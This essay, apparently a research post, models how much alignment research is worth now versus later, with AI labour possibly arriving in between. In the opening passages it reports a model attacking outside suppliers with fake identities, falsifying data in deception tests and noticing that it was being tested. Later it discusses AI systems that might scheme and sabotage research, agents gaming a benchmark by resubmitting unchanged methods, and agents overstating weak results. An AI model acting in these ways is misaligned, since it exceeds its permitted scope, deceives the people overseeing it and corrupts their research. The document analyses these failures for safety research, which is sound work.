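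Outside testers drew more cautious conclusions than the table suggests. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software suppliers, sometimes using fake identities to win developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a task in which Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples, or 51% at its highest reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

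These results are evidence about z/D more than about D. OpenAI had changed its alignment methods throughout training, from the choice of initial data to the grading of answers, so fewer failures could mean that difficulty rose but alignment work grew faster. Separating z from D would require knowing how much more alignment work went into Astra than into Sol.

The results suggest that one part of the problem can become harder while another improves. Teaching a model to behave well on tasks that people can check seems to have kept pace with capability, while checking the rest by reading the model's reasoning has become harder. Hubinger expected behaviour to become a worse guide as models improve, but saw no fundamental reason why inspecting a model's internal processes should get harder. A commenter disagreed, citing early signs that models can manipulate their own thoughts. Astra's control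 over its written reasoning is a related warning, though written reasoning is not the same as internal processes. All this evidence comes from one pair of models at one company, which also expects further capability jumps. A September 2026 essay published by OpenAI predicts jumps "of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years.

### Growth that brings its own remedy

Economists have studied a similar race between danger and safety. In a 2025 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, as restated in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the yearly risk of extinction is

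m = m₀ × C^ε × f^β,

where C is consumption, f is the share of output that people consume, and m₀, ε and β are constants. Richer economies are more dangerous, and people lower the danger by consuming a smaller share and spending the rest on safety. With invented values of ε = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of consumption doubles the yearly risk. To bring the risk back down, f has to fall from 1 to 0.71, so 29% of output goes to safety.

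Consumption corresponds roughly to capability in D, and safety spending to z. But z accumulates, while in this formula only the current share counts, so the protection ends when the spending stops. Another difference is that the risk never reaches zero. If it stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and in the long run its chance of survival goes to zero. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% a year, the chance of surviving forever is about 95%.

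People in these models choose how much to spend on safety. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they shift spending towards safety. Risk first rises and then falls, unless something such as a failure to coordinate prevents the shift. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model implies that faster growth raises the risk in each year but can lower the total risk, because society becomes rich enough to make the shift sooner and spends fewer years in danger.

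The ratio model shows how much extra work this argument requires for alignment. Suppose AI progress speeds up, so that ten years' rise in difficulty happens in five. If effort keeps growing at 21% a year, it will be 2.6 times smaller than on the slower path when difficulty reaches the same level, which lowers the chance of success by 8 percentage points in the box. The faster path is better only if it attracts enough extra work to close that gap. There is little sign of this so far, since the technical field seems to be growing more slowly than capabilities research.

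## The value of work today if far more work is done later

The AI systems that may make alignment harder may also do much of the research on it. Most of the total effort could then come in the last few years before the deadline. A researcher-year is worth less the more total effort there is by the deadline, so this later work lowers the value of work done today. On the invented problem, a researcher-year is worth a hundredth as much if the total will be 100,000 researcher-years as it is if the total will be 1,000.

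### Preparing for early or late AI

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt asked whether safety researchers should prepare for roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years or in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone in 2015 thought the later period much more likely. But if AI arrives then, many more people will have worked on safety, so one more researcher-year will count for less.

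His first model assumes that extra work today does not change how much other people do. The value of preparing for early AI relative to late AI is then the product of the first three ratios in the table. His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
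| Relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ relevance to late AI | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The model includes the second ratio because people can better predict what will be useful against AI that is close. With the median values, the model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is worth about three times as much as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely.

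The second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that work attracts more work. The total work on each problem grows exponentially until someone needs the solution, so a researcher who raises today's total by 1% also raises the final total by 1%. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same at any date, so the deadline doesn't affect its value. The value of a researcher-year depends instead on how much it adds, in proportion, to the work done so far. Multiplying the first ratio in the table by the last gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at early AI.

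Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in different directions and thought the truth lay between them. He was confident only that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical one in the other. More tentatively, he thought the field should put more work into preparing for early AI. He suspected that people avoid such work because AI probably won't come soon, and twenty years of preparation would then look wasted.

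The estimates could support almost any conclusion, since the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every ratio and 153 with the highest. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as he acknowledged. If returns followed a square root instead, the tenfold difference in total work would count as a factor of only 3.2, and the two kinds of work would be worth almost exactly the same.

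He also noted that the third ratio should compare the expected values of one divided by the total, because the marginal value depends on that quantity. Suppose the total for early AI is known and the five guesses are equally likely totals for late AI. On average, a researcher-year on late AI is then worth as much as if the late total were 4.6 times the early one, and the first model's answer falls from 3.3 to 1.5. The guess of 1.4 alone accounts for about two thirds of that average value.

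He counts AI as early if it arrives by 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is three times as likely to arrive by then as after gets 45 from the first model and 9 from the second, if the other medians still hold. The direction of the answer then no longer depends on which model is used.

### Research or recruitment

The growth model does not specify which kinds of work attract more work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), had already argued that some kinds are best done early and others late. Research on a specific risk suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the approach was wrong, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. He thought it quite plausible that such research is worth less than a tenth as much now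 as it would be later.

Four kinds of work gain from an early start:

- Course setting, such as discovering that a movement is training the wrong specialists.
- Self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, which pays off for longer if it comes sooner.
- Growth, including investment and recruitment.
- Research that people can do only in sequence, because each stage needs the previous one. Ord was least sure of this one, since the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

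Ord thought that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. In the growth model, if the technical field grows by 21% a year and an extra researcher-year grows with it, that researcher-year becomes a hundred after 24 years. He expected most of the AI risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, so his figure was reasonable for someone writing in 2014. With ten years left, the researcher-year becomes only 6.7, and with three years left 1.8, before allowing for training the recruits.

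Recruitment therefore loses most of its advantage over research as the deadline approaches. Ord expected career advice to shift over the decades from movement building to gaining flexible resources, such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, the last stage has arrived. Ord warned that a movement can grow too fast, since rapid growth may change its values or make it more likely to collapse. He thought some early research was still worthwhile for its side effects, such as showing whether a risk is credible or persuading academics to take it seriously.

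### A vast workforce that may not arrive

AI labour could increase the total far more than recruitment ever did. Suppose that total effort by the deadline will be 2,000 researcher-years with a probability of 0.2, because AI systems contribute almost nothing, and 2,000,000 otherwise. The average total is about 1,600,000, which suggests that one more human researcher-year is nearly worthless. But the marginal value depends on the average of 1/z:

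0.2 ÷ 2,000 + 0.8 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.0001004.

A researcher-year has the same expected value as it would if the total were known to be just under 10,000. Using the average total therefore understates that value by a factor of 160. Over 99% of the value comes from the one-in-five chance that help never arrives.

| Chance of little AI help | Average total | Certain total with the same marginal value | Understated by a factor of |
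|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600,000 | 10,000 | 160 |
| 5% | 1,900,000 | 39,000 | 48 |
| 1% | 1,980,000 | 182,000 | 11 |

The size of the larger total hardly matters in this calculation. If it were two billion instead of two million, a researcher-year would lose 0.4% of its value. The chance of little help matters much more, and cutting it from 20% to 1% makes a researcher-year 18 times less valuable. The result also holds with more than two possible worlds. If the total is log-uniformly distributed between 2,000 and 2,000,000, its average is 289,000, but a researcher-year is worth as much as it would be if the total were known to be about 14,000.

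The calculation assumes that a doubling of effort is worth the same with or without AI help. The world without help would no longer account for most of the value if a doubling there were worth about 250 times less. This can be true for someone who is fairly confident that alignment requires an enormous amount of work. Under a bell curve with a median of 10,000,000 researcher-years and a spread of s = 1, about three quarters of the value comes from the world with AI help, because the 2,000 researcher-years done without that help are far too few.

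### Why help might not come

AI systems might help little with safety research even if they are capable of doing it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith expects that AI systems able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research as well as the best people. If so, the bad case is that capable systems exist but people fail to get good research out of them in time.

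He lists several ways this could happen. People may be unable to tell good research from bad. The systems may be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing power, and so sabotage their research or hold back their best work. Alignment is a young field with few finished examples or experts to train a system on, and developers may not do the tedious work of adapting AI systems to it. Developers may have a capable and trustworthy AI researcher but give it too little time or computing power.

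People can work on most of these now, which gives early work a second use. If the difficulty prior runs from 10 to 10,000,000 researcher-years, wide enough to contain both totals, each doubling of research adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a solution. That chance is 38% with 2,000 researcher-years and 88% with 2,000,000. Work that lowered the chance of little help from 20% to 19% would add half a percentage point to the chance of a solution. Adding as much through direct research would take about 690 researcher-years, nearly a year's work for the whole technical field.

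Work that makes later AI researchers faster can be valuable in the same way, but only if those researchers arrive. To match a researcher-year of direct research in this example, a researcher-year of preparation would have to raise the later workforce's useful output by 0.0125%, or 250 researcher-years. Nobody knows whether preparation usually achieves this. It could if the entire workforce uses one person's training data or test methods, but such work is also subject to Ord's nearsightedness, because people are preparing for systems they have not seen.

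Under Carlsmith's central proposal, early work is more like a required part of the problem than a small addition to a large total. He suggests aiming first for Leike's target, an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He argues that building this system can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also do so with the system's help. He used to ask how hard alignment would be for humans alone, but that now seems to him the wrong question.

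This plan succeeds only if people first build the trustworthy researcher and it then helps solve the remaining problems. The later workforce contributes only to the second step. If it raises the chance of completing that step from 20% to 80%, a researcher-year spent on the first step becomes four times as valuable. A vast future workforce can therefore raise the value of work today, as long as the workforce cannot exist without that work. But weaker AI systems can also help with the first step, and their labour makes each human researcher-year on that step less valuable.

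A commenter on *can we safely automate alignment research* doubted that alignment could keep up with capabilities under any such plan. Capabilities research has objective measures of success, such as revenue, and its developers can recover from failures and try again. Alignment research depends on human judgement that may be wrong, and a bad enough failure may be final. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. If the commenter is right, the large total of 2,000,000 will tend to come with a much higher difficulty D.

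### Research that people have to check

If people discard most of what AI systems produce, the later total is smaller, but it has to be much smaller to change the conclusion. If only a tenth of the AI output in the example is usable, the chance of a solution falls from 88% to 72%. If only a thousandth is usable, total effort is about 4,000 and the chance is 43%, not much better than without AI help.

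When a shortage of human checkers limits how much AI output can be used, AI labour multiplies each person's contribution instead of diluting it. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one person can check 50 researcher-years of AI output in a year, and that nobody uses unchecked output. With 500 people checking, the usable output is 25,000 researcher-years a year, and one more person adds 50. That raises the total by one part in 500, the same proportion as in a field of 500 people with no AI. This holds only while human checking remains the limit, and people will be trying hard to remove that limit.

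Some kinds of research are harder to check than others. Carlsmith distinguishes work that improves a single measured number, "normal science" that experts judge by experiments and formal reasoning, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because humanity has a good record of judging normal science. People could then use a large amount of automated empirical research to improve their methods for checking conceptual research, for example by having AI systems debate each other's claims or testing whether a system trained on easy problems behaves well on harder ones.

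He concedes that experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, which makes "top human level" hard to define. Experts also usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they may not know this about an AI system.

Research done by AI can have negative value, because developers may trust work that contains the unnoticed errors *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent just before the stakes rise. Two million researcher-years of work that shares one undetected mistake could leave humanity worse off than 2,000 researcher-years of work that people know is inadequate.

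### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 gave the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, research problems that differ in how easily anyone can check the answer.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, a team of five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw the scores before trying again, for up to 48 hours. In all ten cases, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

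For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API use, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison with humans is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. This did no visible harm on these benchmarks, but it would matter if alignment needs a new approach, because 150 such attempts contain far fewer than 150 separate ideas. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that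 resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

A smaller test, in which one model helped align a slightly more capable one, is the most relevant to Carlsmith's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

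*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on problems with no benchmark. The researchers gave an Opus 4.8 agent six days, $3,000 of API credit and access to GPUs to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

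The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of the API budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

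The evidence is only two papers, graded by people who knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions their own way. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Still, the contrast between the experiments fits Carlsmith's categories. Human work on failures that already have a benchmark probably faces heavy dilution soon, while human work on choosing the right problem or inventing the benchmark faces much less.

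### How much AI labour reaches alignment

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

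The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. These figures cover all AI research at the company, and a Claude model did the rating, so they are weak evidence about alignment research in particular.

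According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August, and safety work received about 12% of the computing power that went to AI-driven research in one week of July. If 12% of the agents worked on safety, those 3,600 agents, running all year, would work roughly as many hours as 15,800 people.

How much research effort these agent-hours represent depends on their quality. If an agent-hour were worth 5% of a researcher-hour, one company's agents would supply about 790 researcher-years a year, slightly more than the whole technical AI safety field. At 0.5%, they would supply 79. The agents also have to share limited human attention. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 reach a person. That monitoring looks for dangerous actions, not bad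 research, but it shows how little human checking a workforce of this size receives.

AI labour is also speeding up capabilities, which brings the deadline closer. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating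 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

If progress stays twice as fast, a deadline that was ten years away arrives in five. At 21% growth, human researchers would have done about 9,100 researcher-years of technical work by the deadline instead of 23,500. If AI contributes little to alignment, each human researcher-year would be worth 2.6 times as much, though the total chance of success would be lower.

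### Waiting for better researchers

In the example with a 20% chance of little help, spending money on a researcher today is worth almost seven times as much in expectation as saving it to buy AI labour later, even on the generous assumption that an agent-hour is as good as a researcher-hour. At $300,000 a researcher-year and $4 an agent-hour, the price of one researcher-year buys 75,000 agent-hours, or a year's work by 37 people. The saved money therefore adds 37 researcher-years to a total of 2,000,000 in four worlds out of five, while hiring a researcher today adds one researcher-year to a total of 2,000 in the fifth.

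The comparison reverses if AI labour becomes more than seven times cheaper or better before the donor spends the money, which is easy to imagine. It also changes if the donor could still hire people after learning that help was not coming. Saving keeps that option open, but the people would have to be available, trained and able to finish before the deadline.

The field as a whole can prepare both for a future with AI help and for one without it. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI instead of one strategy for both, and Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world should shape the whole portfolio of work. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about AI labour. Some people can do research that would matter if the help never comes, while others build the tests, training data and checking methods that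 would make the help useful. An individual choosing between them mostly needs to know which group is smaller relative to its importance, but there are no good counts of either.
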